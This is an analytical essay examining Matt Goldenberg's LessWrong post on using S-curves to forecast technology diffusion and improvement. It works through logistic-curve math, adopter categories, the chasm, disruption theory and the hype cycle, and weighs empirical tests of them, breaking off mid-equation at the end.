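# Matt Goldenberg's "S-Curves for Trend Forecasting": the model and its claims

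## The post and its basic model: feedback, constraints and two kinds of curve

An S-curve, or sigmoid, describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off. Animal populations in a limited habitat often grow roughly this way, as do many epidemics and the sales of many new products. Forecasters have long used the shape to guess how far a trend will run. Matt Goldenberg applied it to technology in *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting*, a post he published in early 2019 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, forecasting and artificial intelligence. The post is a short collection of rules of thumb, with no data of its own. Its main claim is that technologies both spread and improve along S-curves, often several in succession, and that people unaware of this pattern misjudge a technology's future in predictable ways.

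### Publication, review and revision

Goldenberg later said he wrote the post because he saw LessWrong users making what he considered mistakes about trends and innovation. He assumed that explaining the models they were missing would be enough to correct those mistakes. The first reactions were positive. A moderator curated the post, which puts it in front of more readers, and praised it for explaining complex ideas briefly and accessibly, though he would have liked links to a standard reference for each idea.

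The post did less well in LessWrong's 2019 Review, a retrospective vote on that year's posts that ended around the start of February 2021. In *Zvi's 2019 Reviews*, Zvi Mowshowitz called it well explained, with "a few useful nuggets", but not essential enough for the book that the moderators were compiling from the best posts. He had known about S-curves for a long time and found it hard to say how much they would teach anyone else. Another reviewer, Hamnox, thought the concept was important but the post very light on evidence and references, and objected to using the word "evolution" for anything other than breeding populations. A reader with some forecasting experience disagreed, calling the post a gem and wishing they had read it ten years earlier. The site's more established users, who made up 61 of the 88 voters, ranked it 99th of 116 posts.

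Goldenberg mostly agreed with the critics. In his review he called his original plan "a bit naive", because people who learn a new model do not automatically apply it to what they already believe. They need to see specific cases of reasoning that goes wrong without the model. Only one part of the post gave such a case, and he noticed that this part had the most impact. He defended the word "evolution", saying that cosmologists also use it for change over time, and then revised the post.

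The revised version has a "Common Mistake" passage after almost every idea, but it does not mark which text is new. The dates matter because these passages contain Goldenberg's remarks on machine learning and cryptocurrency, and a prediction from 2019 deserves more credit than the same prediction from 2021. The passage on confusing S-curves with exponential growth is very probably original, since Goldenberg told a commenter that seeing this misconception everywhere was one of his reasons for writing. In his self-review, Goldenberg counts only one "Common Mistake" part, so most of the other passages probably came with the revision, around the turn of 2021, but their dating is uncertain.

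### How feedback and a constraint make an S

Positive feedback means that growth causes more growth. Owners of a new device tell their friends about it, some of the friends buy one, and they tell more friends. A constraint is whatever limits the growth, such as price, usability or an assumption in the design. Goldenberg explains the S-curve using only these two things. Feedback speeds up growth, and the constraint then slows it down. Modis (2007, *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*) lists much the same ingredients for what he calls natural growth: a "species" that can multiply and a niche with a finite capacity.

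Goldenberg gives no equation. The simplest mathematical S-curve, the logistic curve, follows from this one:

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/L)

Here y is the amount of whatever is growing (such as the percentage of households that own the device), t is time, and dy/dt is the speed at which y changes. The factor r is the growth rate without any constraint. Multiplying by y supplies the positive feedback, since twice as many owners recruit twice as many new ones. L is the ceiling on y, and the bracket represents the constraint. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential, so y rises by about the same percentage every year. As y approaches L, the bracket approaches zero, and so does growth.

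The inflection point lies in between, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. For the logistic curve, it comes at exactly half the ceiling L, because the product y·(1 − y/L) is largest at y = L/2. Solving the equation gives y = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the time of the inflection point. The growth rate r, the ceiling L and the midpoint t₀ therefore determine the whole curve.

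Suppose 1% of households own the device today, the ceiling is 100%, and r is 0.5 a year. The table compares the logistic curve with an exponential that has the same r and starting point.

| Year | Logistic curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 7% | 7% |
| 8 | 36% | 55% |
| 12 | 80% | 403% |
| 16 | 97% | 2,981% |

For the first four years a survey of households could hardly tell the two apart. By year 12 the exponential has four devices' worth of owners for every household in the country. (On a chart with a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, the early part of an S-curve looks straight too, which is one reason why the mistake is so easy to make.)

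The bracket could also take other forms. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, another LessWrong post, tries several. Some slow growth more at the start than the logistic does, some slow it less, and one doesn't slow it at all until a constraint suddenly takes effect. The resulting curves behave very similarly around one point, then end up "all over the place". Goldenberg's verbal model covers all of them, since it requires only that some constraint eventually limits growth. It is therefore more general than the logistic equation, but much less specific about when growth will begin to slow and how high it will go. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports that even fitted curves tend to forecast poorly until the data extend past the inflection point.

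### What happens when a constraint breaks

In Goldenberg's model, when someone breaks the constraint that made growth level off, the feedback speeds growth up again until it hits another constraint. A long trend can therefore consist of overlapping S-curves, each beginning when a constraint is broken.

In the logistic equation, breaking a constraint amounts to raising L. Suppose growth has nearly stopped at y = 95 under a ceiling of 100, and an invention lifts the ceiling to 300. The bracket jumps from 0.05 to about 0.68, so growth becomes almost fourteen times as fast, with r unchanged. Real cases would be smoother, because an invention takes time to reach its users. Breaking a constraint can also help less than expected, because a second one may soon limit growth. Someone growing bacteria may expect the food to last six hours but see growth falter after three, because waste products have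 started killing the bacteria, which extra food would not prevent.

To give readers a feel for the process, Goldenberg recommends *Invisible asymptotes*, an essay by former Amazon analyst Eugene Wei. Wei describes a first job in strategic planning that involved forecasting the company's growth up to ten years ahead. Forecasts for the next few months, and even the next year, were accurate, but the long run was harder to predict. Wei could look up the size of the world book market and measure how many people had heard of Amazon, but could not tell why some of them bought there and others did not. Wei uses "invisible asymptote" to mean the ceiling that a company's growth will hit if the company continues on its current path.

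Amazon used two surveys to find out what would limit its growth. A single-question pop-up after an order asked customers why they did not buy from Amazon more often, and an outside firm asked people who had never shopped there why not. Both groups pointed to shipping fees. Amazon first showed customers that even with shipping they were paying less than at the local bookstore (most of them paid no sales tax at Amazon then), but they did not care. It then introduced Super Saver Shipping, which made delivery free on orders of $25 or more, but people ordered less often because they waited until they had $25 worth of things to buy. Amazon's next program was Prime, which lets customers pay for shipping in advance. Financial models of Prime produced very different results depending on the assumptions about demand, and Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, launched it without testing. Wei calls the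 resulting shift in demand "stunning".

Wei says Amazon removed this ceiling long before reaching it, so nobody observed the predicted flattening. He also gives no sales figures to show how much difference Prime made. Still, two surveys of different people both pointed to shipping fees, and demand responded when Amazon dealt with them, which is fairly good evidence that the fees were holding the company back. Most forecasters are in a worse position. Wei points out that companies creating new kinds of business often have no equivalent of the book market to measure themselves against, and an outsider cannot put a pop-up question to a company's customers.

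The same essay discusses Twitter as a less successful case. Its user growth had been flat for quite some time when Wei wrote, and Wei believed that the core product had already reached almost everyone in the world who would like it. The things its fans enjoyed, such as the stream of short texts in what looked like random order, put most people off. Wei thought that no amount of tweaking would change that, though other products based on the same messaging service might appeal to other people.

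### Endless growth, or the end of growth

The first error Goldenberg describes is forgetting that constraints exist and expecting exponential growth forever. It starts when people call an S-curve exponential growth. He allows that this "isn't necessarily wrong", and the table above shows that the two are nearly the same far below the ceiling. When growth slows, the same people are liable to overreact and conclude that it is over, without considering that the trend may have hit one constraint among several and that another S-curve may follow.

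This gives a forecaster two opposite warnings, and a forecaster can't tell from the model alone which one applies. Amazon and Twitter both faced a ceiling, but according to Wei their customers differed. People who disliked shipping fees still wanted the books, whereas people who disliked Twitter did not want what it offered. So a forecaster who sees or expects a slowdown should try to name the constraint and then ask whether anyone has a plausible way to break it. A reader of Goldenberg's post worried about people who skip the second step. If they believe that all growth plateaus, they will expect every fast-growing economy to end up like Japan or Europe, and may accept a limit they could have overcome.

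People still disagree about how much weight the eventual bend deserves. In the discussion under *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, a later LessWrong post, one participant argued that a model with the bend is better than one without it, because everyone knows the bend will come. Someone replied that a forecaster who includes the bend should state the curve's minimum, maximum and midpoint, ideally with error bars, or say that the midpoint is too far off to matter for the forecast's purpose. This seems right, because a forecast that growth will slow "eventually" is compatible with almost any pattern of growth over the next ten years.

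Scott Alexander discusses the same dispute as it applies to AI in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). He proposes that if we know nothing about what drives a trend, our median guess should be that it will keep its shape for as long again as it already has. Most people date AI's "scaling era" from 2019, so the median guess in 2026 would be about seven more years. The rule is only for people who know nothing about the causes, and Goldenberg advises learning about them. But the rule does give such people a reason not to conclude that an exponential is about to end just because every exponential ends eventually.

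### Spreading and improving

So far, y could stand for anything. For a technology, Goldenberg distinguishes two things y might measure and gives each its own curve.

A diffusion curve tracks how many people have adopted a technology. Goldenberg illustrates it with a chart of technologies spreading through US households. The feedback loop is word of mouth, and the constraints are barriers that keep some part of the market from adopting, such as a high price or a product that is too hard to use. Shipping fees at Amazon were one such barrier. Each segment of the market has its own smaller S-curve, and these add up to a larger one for the whole market. Goldenberg concedes that real diffusion curves rarely look as neat as the ideal one.

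An evolution curve tracks how a technology improves on some desirable property, such as hardware speed in Goldenberg's chart. The feedback loop comes from the understanding and expertise that people gain as the technology spreads, and the constraint is a basic assumption in the design. Engineers first make a fundamental leap, then refine it with what they learn from its growing use. The refinements bring smaller and smaller gains until only another fundamental innovation will help. The transistor was such an innovation, since no further refinement of the vacuum tube could have produced a modern processor.

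Of the two charts, only the diffusion curve has an upper limit known from the start, a difference that Goldenberg does not mention but that matters a great deal to a forecaster. The share of households that own something cannot exceed 100%, although the true ceiling may be far lower. Physics also sets some limit on hardware speed, but the ceiling that matters in practice is that of the current design, and engineers may discover it only as their improvements begin to shrink.

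Each kind of curve can start the other. An innovation that overcomes a constraint on quality may open a market of people who had no use for the earlier version, starting a new diffusion curve. As a technology reaches more people, they find new uses for it, which gives engineers a reason to improve it.

The second error Goldenberg describes is to assume, because of these links, that the two curves follow the same cycle. Most often, people see that an innovation has saturated its market and conclude that it has "reached its final form". Television is a counterexample. Nearly every American household had a set decades before high-definition flat screens arrived, so the diffusion curve had leveled off while picture quality could still improve a great deal. Similarly, Wei thinks that curbing abuse on Twitter would make the service better for existing users but attract few new ones.

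Goldenberg separates the curves because they have different feedback loops and constraints, so he sees "no reason to expect" that one leveling off will cause the other to do so. This is somewhat too strong on his own definitions. If expertise from diffusion drives the evolution curve, a technology that stalls with very few users also loses much of the experience that would have improved it. The claim is much more plausible for a technology that has saturated a large market, as television had, because owners keep using it and buying replacements, and manufacturers keep learning from them. A stall at 2% of households may look as flat on an adoption chart as one at 98%, but it leaves far fewer people paying for improvements.

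## The phases the post names and the signs it reads from them

A forecaster needs to know which phase a technology has reached to tell an early stall from a late one. *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* offers seven patterns for identifying the phase, two about diffusion and five about evolution. Goldenberg took all of them from other people, mostly academics and business consultants. The post also includes six "Common Mistake" passages, and most describe people dismissing a technology because of a sign that is also common among technologies that later succeed.

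### Who adopts first, and the gap that may follow

The first pattern comes from Everett Rogers, a communication scholar who studied how new ideas spread. Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, sorts people into five groups by how early they adopt something relative to the rest of their community. The groups, with their conventional shares of adopters, are innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority (the next 34%), the late majority (the next 34%) and laggards (the last 16%). Goldenberg thinks that knowing each group's traits gives a broad idea of what to expect and how to speed up or slow down adoption.

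The percentages are shares of everyone who will ever adopt the technology, a number nobody knows until the curve is nearly complete. A million users could be the first 2.5% of a market of forty million, or all of a market of one million. So while a technology is still spreading, a forecaster can learn little about how widely it has been adopted from the sizes of the groups, and has to look at what the users are like.

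According to Rogers, innovators look for new ideas, have contacts well beyond their own community and cope better than others with uncertainty. The very first adopters persuade few others, because their neighbors often regard them as deviants and give their views little weight. Wider adoption depends more on opinion leaders, whose advice others follow and who mostly respect local norms. Rogers describes a health worker who spent two years urging the housewives of Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of two hundred families, to boil their drinking water, and persuaded only eleven. One woman who boiled her water was chronically ill, and by local custom only the sick drank boiled water. Another came from the highlands, and her neighbors shunned her. The health worker had concentrated on women like these and ignored the village's opinion leaders.

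The second pattern is the chasm. Moore, in *Crossing the Chasm, 3rd Edition*, places it between the early adopters, who will make sacrifices to be first, and the early majority, who wait until they know a technology makes them more productive. Business Queensland's *Categories of customers*, a government guide that uses Moore's groups, adds that innovators tolerate glitches and improvise their own fixes, while early adopters care little about price but demand personal support. A product can satisfy both innovators and early adopters but be far too unfinished for the early majority. Goldenberg therefore describes the chasm as a single constraint on diffusion that often takes several improvements to overcome, which is why many technologies get stuck there.

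Rogers did not believe in the chasm. Schirtzinger's *Chasm Crossing Confusion* quotes him as saying that past research shows "no support for this claim", because people's readiness to adopt varies continuously, without sharp breaks between groups. Schirtzinger, who advises high-tech companies, defends a narrower version of the idea, in which the chasm exists only for products that require new learning or experience and applies to each use of a technology separately. If most hospitals in a region monitor diabetes patients remotely, that use has crossed the chasm, but other uses of remote monitoring may not have.

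Goldenberg associates these two patterns with the mistake of dismissing a technology because only a small group of unusual people uses it. He argues that most technologies that later spread widely went through such a phase, and that many got stuck in it for a while. He therefore considers even a long stall at this stage "very little evidence" against a technology, and gives cryptocurrency as an example. A long stall past the chasm is better evidence against a technology, since it may have reached everyone who wants it.

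Rogers describes an extreme case of an innovation that stalled but was eventually adopted. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships, and they stayed healthy. By halfway through the voyage, scurvy had killed 110 of the 278 sailors on the other three. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795. In Los Molinas, by contrast, the few unusual adopters did not start a wider trend. Counting the users and noting how odd they were would not have distinguished the two cases.

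The kind of technology matters too. The Open University's *Adopter categorisation*, a page from a free online course, summarizes Markus's 1987 argument about interactive media such as the telephone and email. These become more useful as more people use them, so they either spread very rapidly or, if they never reach a critical mass of users, fall into disuse. Lemon juice works just as well when only one sailor uses it, but a currency becomes more useful as more people accept it, so Goldenberg may have picked an example for which a long stall is a worse sign than usual.

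### From prototype to commodity

The first evolution pattern has four stages and comes from Simon Wardley, a business strategist who analyzed news articles about different technologies. Someone builds a prototype, specialists build custom versions for particular customers, companies sell competing products, and then the products become so alike that buyers treat them as a commodity. Goldenberg uses the stage to predict how companies will compete, which working methods will bring improvements, and what large changes a company must make to keep up with its market.

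The corresponding mistake is to assume that people will keep making money from a technology the way they do now. Goldenberg had seen people analyze machine learning as if AI companies would keep selling distinct products. He expected machine learning to become a utility, which would change how those companies compete. Unlike the others, this passage predicts a change in the market without predicting whether the technology will succeed.

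Products can become commodities while still differing from one another, although Goldenberg describes commodities as "all basically the same". Once several products meet all of a buyer's needs, the buyer has no reason to pay for the remaining differences. A product's stage can also depend on who is buying it. By about 1988, 5.25-inch disk drives were a commodity to makers of desktop computers, who bought them mainly on price, while buyers in higher-end markets still paid a substantial premium for them over the older 8-inch drives. Goldenberg applies his diffusion patterns to separate parts of a market, but his evolution patterns only to single innovations and to a trend as a whole.

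The next pattern, simplicity–complexity–simplicity, comes from TRIZ, a theory of invention that the Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller based on thousands of patents. A new approach starts simple. Engineers make it more complex so that it covers more cases and fails less often, then reduce it to its essentials. The simplified version can become a component of other inventions, and Goldenberg thinks its simplicity also lets it become a commodity.

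Goldenberg argues that an approach whose complexity is growing while its gains shrink may only be near the midpoint of its curve, with the simplification still to come. People often conclude instead that it is a dead end. He would accept that conclusion if "other indicators" showed that the curve was nearly over, but he does not name any.

This advice fits poorly with the basic model. On a logistic curve, gains shrink only after the midpoint, so someone who sees them shrinking is probably past the midpoint of that curve. The advice makes more sense for a long trend made of overlapping S-curves, where added complexity brings one curve to its end and simplification starts the next. But the end of a curve looks much the same whether or not another follows, so growing complexity is weak evidence about whether the trend will continue.

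### Disruption, hype and price

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business scholar, developed the theory of disruptive innovation from a study of the disk-drive industry. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) explain in *Disruptive Innovation* that companies often improve their products faster than customers' needs grow, and end up offering more performance than most customers can use. This lets newcomers enter with a product that is worse on the usual measure but may be smaller, cheaper or more convenient. At first it appeals only to customers on the fringe of the market. The established companies have little reason to respond, because the profits are lower and their best customers do not want the product. The newcomers' product then improves until it is good enough for the mainstream.

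Goldenberg's example is software that gives up flexibility to be simpler. QuickBooks, an accounting program for small businesses, fits this description. Its competitors kept adding reports and required some knowledge of bookkeeping, although most American companies were too small to employ an accountant. QuickBooks did less and was easier to use, and it took 70% of its market within two years.

The mistake here is to assume that the biggest company will win because it has the most resources. Goldenberg concedes that this is often reasonable, since disruptive innovations are much rarer than "sustaining" ones, which improve a product in ways that existing customers already value. Christensen counted 116 new technologies in the disk-drive industry. Established companies led the way in all 111 sustaining ones, so someone who always bet on the leaders would have been right about 96% of the time.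 The other five were disruptive, and that bet would have failed each time, because none of the industry's leaders stayed on top afterward.

To do better than that, a forecaster must recognize a disruptive technology before it wins. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* breaks the theory into four elements: established companies are improving their products, they overshoot what customers need, they can respond to the threat, and they flounder anyway. A forecaster can look for the first three in advance. Even so, a technology may disrupt some companies and not others. Christensen and colleagues point out that the internet disrupted in-store retailers but helped catalogue retailers do what they already did. They also describe established companies that survived a disruption by setting up a separate unit free to pursue the new business.

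The Gartner hype cycle, named after a technology research firm, has five phases. After an initial trigger, expectations rise to a peak, collapse into a trough of disillusionment, recover gradually and settle on a plateau. Goldenberg, who says he knows the model only in passing, uses it to explain how the media exaggerate what an innovation can do for a given group of users. He warns against dismissing a technology just because it was once overhyped, since almost all popular technologies went through a period of hype.

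Goldenberg lists the hype cycle among the evolution patterns, but it tracks expectations, while an evolution curve tracks performance. Expectations can collapse while a technology keeps improving at the same speed. He seems aware of this, because he advises comparing the hype with the technology's position on its evolution curve. A forecaster still has to find that position some other way.

Legal Evolution's *Crossing the Chasm and the Hype Cycle, Part I* (2017) shows how little one can conclude from the hype cycle without such a measure. Gartner had placed several types of AI at the peak of inflated expectations that year, when headlines in the legal press were suggesting that machines would replace lawyers. The article concluded that if Gartner was right, the threat was premature, overblown or both. A law firm would want to know whether the threat would arrive later or might never amount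 to much.

The last pattern is the buying hierarchy of Windermere Associates, a San Francisco firm. Buyers first choose between products on functionality. Once two or more suppliers meet that need, buyers choose on reliability, then convenience, and finally price. Goldenberg, who learned of the hierarchy through Christensen's work, says it loosely matches Wardley's stages. He objects to dismissing a young technology as too expensive before its makers have had a reason to lower the price. In his view, poor reliability, inconvenience or a high price should count against a technology only once the market has reached the stage where buyers choose on that trait and has improved it as far as it can.

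Disk drives again provide some support. In the late 1980s, makers of desktop computers switched rapidly to 3.5-inch drives, even though these cost about 20% more per megabyte, because they wanted smaller machines. But the advice to leave price until last can clash with the theory of disruption. If a newcomer's main attraction is supposed to be a low price, a high price is a serious problem at any stage. The forecaster therefore has to decide which pattern applies before interpreting a high price.

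### The signs side by side

The table summarizes how Goldenberg treats each sign.

| Sign | When he gives it little weight | When he counts it against the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Only a niche uses it | Before the chasm, since most eventual successes pass through a niche | No specific case, though he grants that some technologies stay niche |
| A long stall before the chasm | In general, since many eventual successes get stuck there | No specific case |
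| A long stall after the chasm | If an improvement could open a new market | Otherwise, as a sign of saturation |
| Growing complexity, shrinking gains | When simplification may still follow | When other signs show that the curve is ending |
| Past hype | In general, since almost all popular technologies had it | When expectations far exceed its current level of evolution |
| High price | Before the market has begun to compete on price | After the market has reduced the price as far as it can |
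| A dominant incumbent | When the incumbent overshoots and the newcomer competes on something else | When the newcomer competes on the same measure of performance |

Several of these judgments depend on how far along its curve a technology is, and Goldenberg gives no way to measure that. Fitting a curve to early data does not solve the problem. *Sigmoids behaving badly* explains that data from the growth phase contain little information about the term that slows growth down. Without knowing the curve's ceiling, nobody can say how much of the curve a technology has already covered. Astral Codex Ten gives a recent example. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted several curves to a graph of AI capabilities from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Their forecast showed growth slowing too early, as the next model released after their analysis demonstrated.

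Christensen's disk-drive research suggests looking at what buyers will pay for further improvement as a partial substitute. In 1986 they paid an estimated $4.72 more for each cubic inch cut from a drive's size. By 1989 they paid six cents more, because the drives were now small enough. A falling premium like this shows that buyers are about to start choosing on something else. Estimating it requires price data on many competing products. Such data rarely exist for a technology that has not yet crossed the chasm, the stage at which Goldenberg most wants people to withhold judgment.

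### How much a long stall should count

Goldenberg's argument about niche use is explicitly Bayesian. In Bayesian reasoning, a sign is evidence against success only if it is more common among failures than among successes, and its strength depends on the ratio of the two frequencies. Goldenberg says that most successes pass through a niche phase and that many get stuck there, but he does not say how often failures do the same.

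An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose 10,000 new technologies appear and 5% of them, or 500, eventually spread widely. The table gives three assumptions about how often a forecaster would see the sign in technologies that spread and in those that don't.

| What the forecaster sees | Successes with this sign | Failures with this sign | Chance of success, given the sign |
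|---|---|---|---|
| A niche phase at some point | 95% (475) | 98% (9,310) | 4.9% |
| Still a niche after ten years | 30% (150) | 80% (7,600) | 1.9% |
| Still a niche after ten years, but most failures have vanished by then | 30% (150) | 20% (1,900) | 7.3% |

In the first row, niche use barely changes the forecast, lowering the chance of success from 5% to 4.9%. Goldenberg is right about this case if nearly all successes and nearly all failures start small. The chance is still low, though, since rejecting a weak argument against a technology doesn't make the technology more likely to succeed. His point about hype has the same structure, and holds if failures are overhyped about as often as successes are.

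The second row supports his claim less, because most successes have left the niche within ten years and most failures have not. A ten-year stall therefore cuts the chance of success by more than half. For the stall to be "very little evidence", successes would have to be nearly as likely as failures to stay in the niche that long. For example, if 70% of successes and 80% of failures were still niche after ten years, the chance would fall only to 4.4%.

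In the third row, the stall raises the odds of eventual success, because most failed technologies have lost all their users by then. The most accurate row probably differs by kind of technology. If Markus is right about interactive media, few of their eventual successes spend ten years in a niche, but few of their failures survive that long either. The length of the stall also matters, because the share of eventual successes that have yet to break out can only shrink with time. A thirty-year stall is therefore a worse sign than a five-year one, unless failures disappear at least as fast as successes break out.

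## How strong the evidence for the model is

Goldenberg opens *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* by warning that innovation and business research is "notoriously low quality", and he asks readers to view every idea in the post with that in mind. He is nonetheless impressed that researchers who worked in very different ways kept arriving at the same pattern.

### The argument from agreement

Goldenberg argues that the S-curve pattern deserves some trust, even though each study is weak on its own, because the studies used different methods on different material and all found it. His unstated assumption is that weak studies this different are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. He names three researchers in the post and five in a reply to a commenter. The table follows the reply.

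| Researcher | What they studied, according to Goldenberg | What the S-curve measures |
|---|---|---|
| Everett Rogers | How ideas spread, using ownership of televisions, radios and other products | Share of people who own the product |
| Clayton Christensen | How new firms overtake established ones, using one fast-moving market | Performance |
| Carlota Perez | Broad shifts in society, using historical records | Progress through a historical phase |
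| Genrich Altshuller | How engineers invent, using thousands of patents | Progress of a line of inventions |
| Simon Wardley | How software becomes a commodity, using news stories | Frequency of news stories of a given type |

The reply mistakenly says that Christensen studied the transistor market instead of disk drives, though the post itself correctly mentions only "a specific industry". The mistake doesn't affect the argument, but the choice of industry might weaken it. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh, who assessed the theory of disruption for MIT Sloan Management Review, quote Christensen as writing that no other industry in the history of business had seen such pervasive and rapid change. Disk drives are therefore useful for observing a pattern but provide poor evidence of how common it is.

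The unstated step is the weakest, because studies can use different methods and still share a bias. By Goldenberg's account, Altshuller looked for patents that showed real inventiveness, and Wardley chose technologies that had already become commodities. Television and radio were huge successes. These samples leave out most technologies that reached, say, 2% of households and then disappeared, which would trace a hump instead of an S-curve. The agreement is therefore mainly about how successful technologies grow, and someone forecasting a young technology doesn't yet know whether it will succeed.

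The five researchers also measured very different things, and the same shape can have different causes. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) recalls suggesting to Cesare Marchetti, another veteran of the method, that anything that grows will fit a logistic curve. Marchetti agreed, saying, "Anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." Modis, who had fitted at least 15,000 of these curves by then, took this as a provocation. He asks for more than a good fit, and ideally the thing being measured should multiply and compete for a limited resource. But Marchetti had a point, because the running total of almost any activity that starts, peaks and dies away will rise slowly, then quickly, then level off.

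Even in ownership data, an S-curve does not show that word of mouth played a part. If nobody talked about television and each household bought a set once it could afford one, a steadily falling price could still produce an S-curve without any feedback between buyers. This would happen if most households could afford similar amounts, with a few much richer and a few much poorer. The shape does rule out some explanations. If a fixed fraction of the remaining households bought a set every year, ownership would grow fastest in the first year, with no slow start. The agreement that impressed Goldenberg is therefore decent evidence that successful technologies tend to start slowly and level off, but much weaker evidence that feedback and constraints are the reason.

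### Whether the model could be wrong

A commenter asked Goldenberg how to tell when a trend is not made of S-curves, when the model should discourage a forecaster from predicting at all, and whether any of the model was falsifiable. The worry is reasonable, because with enough overlapping S-curves a forecaster can describe any rising trend after the fact. The forecaster can say that growth continues because the curve has not bent yet, stops because it has met a constraint, and resumes because someone has broken the constraint.

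Goldenberg conceded that innovation research is hard to falsify and prone to "just-so stories". He repeated the argument from agreement, then called the S-curve a "fake framework", a LessWrong term for a model that people use because it helps them think, without believing it is literally true. He would compare a situation with many such frameworks and adjust his probabilities according to how well each applies, rather than use the S-curve to prove a conclusion. The S-curve should count for more when a forecaster can see both self-reinforcing growth and something that limits it.

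This is a sensible way to use a loose model, but it only partly answers the question. A forecaster needs some record of how often a framework has been right to decide how far it should shift a probability, and Goldenberg provides none. His condition could provide a test, since S-curve forecasts should beat simpler ones by more where feedback and constraints are visible. The patterns he attaches to the curve are more specific and so easier to check, and researchers have tested two of them in some detail.

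### Tests of disruption and the chasm

When statistical studies did not support the theory of disruptive innovation, Christensen replied that their measures were too blunt and that careful case studies would support it. King and Baatartogtokh therefore examined 77 examples of disruption from two of Christensen's books. They questioned at least one expert on each, such as a historian of the industry, without mentioning disruption until the end. The table shows how often the experts doubted each element of the theory.

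| Element of the theory | Cases where experts doubted it |
|---|---|
| Established companies were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) |
| They overshot what customers needed | 60 (78%) |
| They were capable of responding | 30 (39%) |
| They floundered as a result | 29 (38%) |

Only seven cases (9%), including QuickBooks, had all four elements. Given these percentages, four or five cases would be expected to have all four by chance if the elements were unrelated, so seven is not many for examples that the theory's authors chose themselves.

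Overshoot did worst of the elements, failing in 60 of 77 cases. Computer animation, for example, replaced hand animation because drawing by hand cost too much, not because the drawings were better than audiences wanted. One expert, asked about surgery, wondered what overshoot would mean there: "too little risk of death?" A follow-up in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, gives the number of experts as 79, so most of the verdicts probably rest on one expert's judgment each. Some may well be mistaken, but a few errors would not change the overall result for overshoot.

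The theory has also produced bad forecasts. In 2003 Christensen and a co-author predicted that ultrasound would disrupt radiation imaging, but other kinds of scanning improved faster, and ultrasound ended up in specialized uses such as prenatal care. Christensen had earlier warned disk-drive makers, whose industry the theory came from, against ignoring 1.8-inch drives. When an executive at one of them publicly disagreed, Christensen and his co-author replied that he was making the mistake they had warned about. By 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch drives, and larger formats dominated the industry.

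King and Baatartogtokh would keep the theory as a warning, not as a prediction. Goldenberg mostly uses it that way too, to remind readers that the biggest company can lose. He also suggests that it may point to the industries where disruption is more likely. This is harder to defend, because a forecaster would look for industries that overshoot their customers' needs, and most of the theory's own examples lacked overshoot.

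The evidence for the chasm is somewhat stronger. Marketing researchers have looked for it as a "saddle", a deep and lasting drop in a product's sales after takeoff, followed by a recovery. Chandrasekaran and Tellis, in *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, examined historical sales of ten products in 19 countries. They counted a drop as a saddle if sales fell for at least two years in a row, to at least 10% below the earlier peak. They found saddles in 148 of at most 190 combinations of product and country. On average, the drop began nine years after takeoff, when about 30% of the market had the product, and lasted eight years, with sales down 29% at the lowest point.

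Saddles are common, but they may have causes other than a chasm. Chandrasekaran and Tellis also considered recessions and new technology, which can make buyers wait for something better. They reasoned that a chasm, as a gap between groups of buyers, should appear at a similar level of ownership in every country, so a saddle should become more likely as a country approaches the level at which others had theirs. The results supported the chasm explanation for information and entertainment products, and the recession explanation for kitchen and laundry appliances. New technology played a part in both kinds of product.

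The timing also fits poorly with Moore's account, which puts the chasm after the early adopters, at about 16% of eventual buyers. The average saddle started at 30% of the whole market, which is an even larger share of eventual buyers if some people never buy. Products may vary widely around that average, though. Chandrasekaran and Tellis cite earlier work in which mainstream buyers begin to outnumber early ones at between 3% and 33%, depending on the product.

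The mechanism also has some support. *Riding the Saddle* (2002), by Jacob Goldenberg (a marketing researcher, not the author of the LessWrong post), Libai and Muller, simulated individual buyers in an early market and a mainstream market. More than half of the simulated products went through a saddle when buyers communicated little across the two markets, but fewer than 5% did when buyers communicated almost as much across the markets as within them. *Blazing Saddles* (2006), by Jacob Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues, compared a model of this kind with seven real product categories. All except cell phones had a clear saddle, and the model clearly explained the drop in sales in four of those six.

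These findings weaken one of Matt Goldenberg's forecasting signs, that a long stall past the chasm is fairly good evidence of saturation. On a single S-curve of adoption, the number of new owners per year peaks at the inflection point and then falls for good, and a saddle looks the same in its first years. Someone who took several years of falling sales at 30% ownership for the end of growth would often have been wrong. The sales figures may overstate the error, because they include repeat purchases, and part of a recovery may come from existing owners replacing what they have. The saddle studies can't show how many technologies fall into the chasm and stay there, because Chandrasekaran and Tellis deliberately left out products that never took off.

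### Why early data do not show where the bend is

Someone who accepts all of these patterns still has to work out where a technology is on its curve. For example, two technologies could follow logistic curves with the same growth rate, r = 0.5 a year, but one levels off at 100 units and the other at 1,000. The first reaches its midpoint at 10 years and the second at 14.6 years.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | How much higher the second curve is |
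|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 8% |
| 7 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 20% |
| 10 | 50 | 91 | 82% |
| 20 | 99 | 937 | 843% |

If the yearly figures can be off by 10% in either direction, a forecaster could not reliably tell these curves apart in year 5, even though one technology will end up about ten times as big as the other. A real forecaster has only one series and must notice when its growth begins to slow. By year 5, growth on the smaller curve has fallen from 0.50 to 0.46 a year, and errors of this size would easily hide that change.

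The algebra shows why. Far below the ceiling, the logistic curve is approximately

y ≈ L·e^(−r·t₀)·e^(rt)

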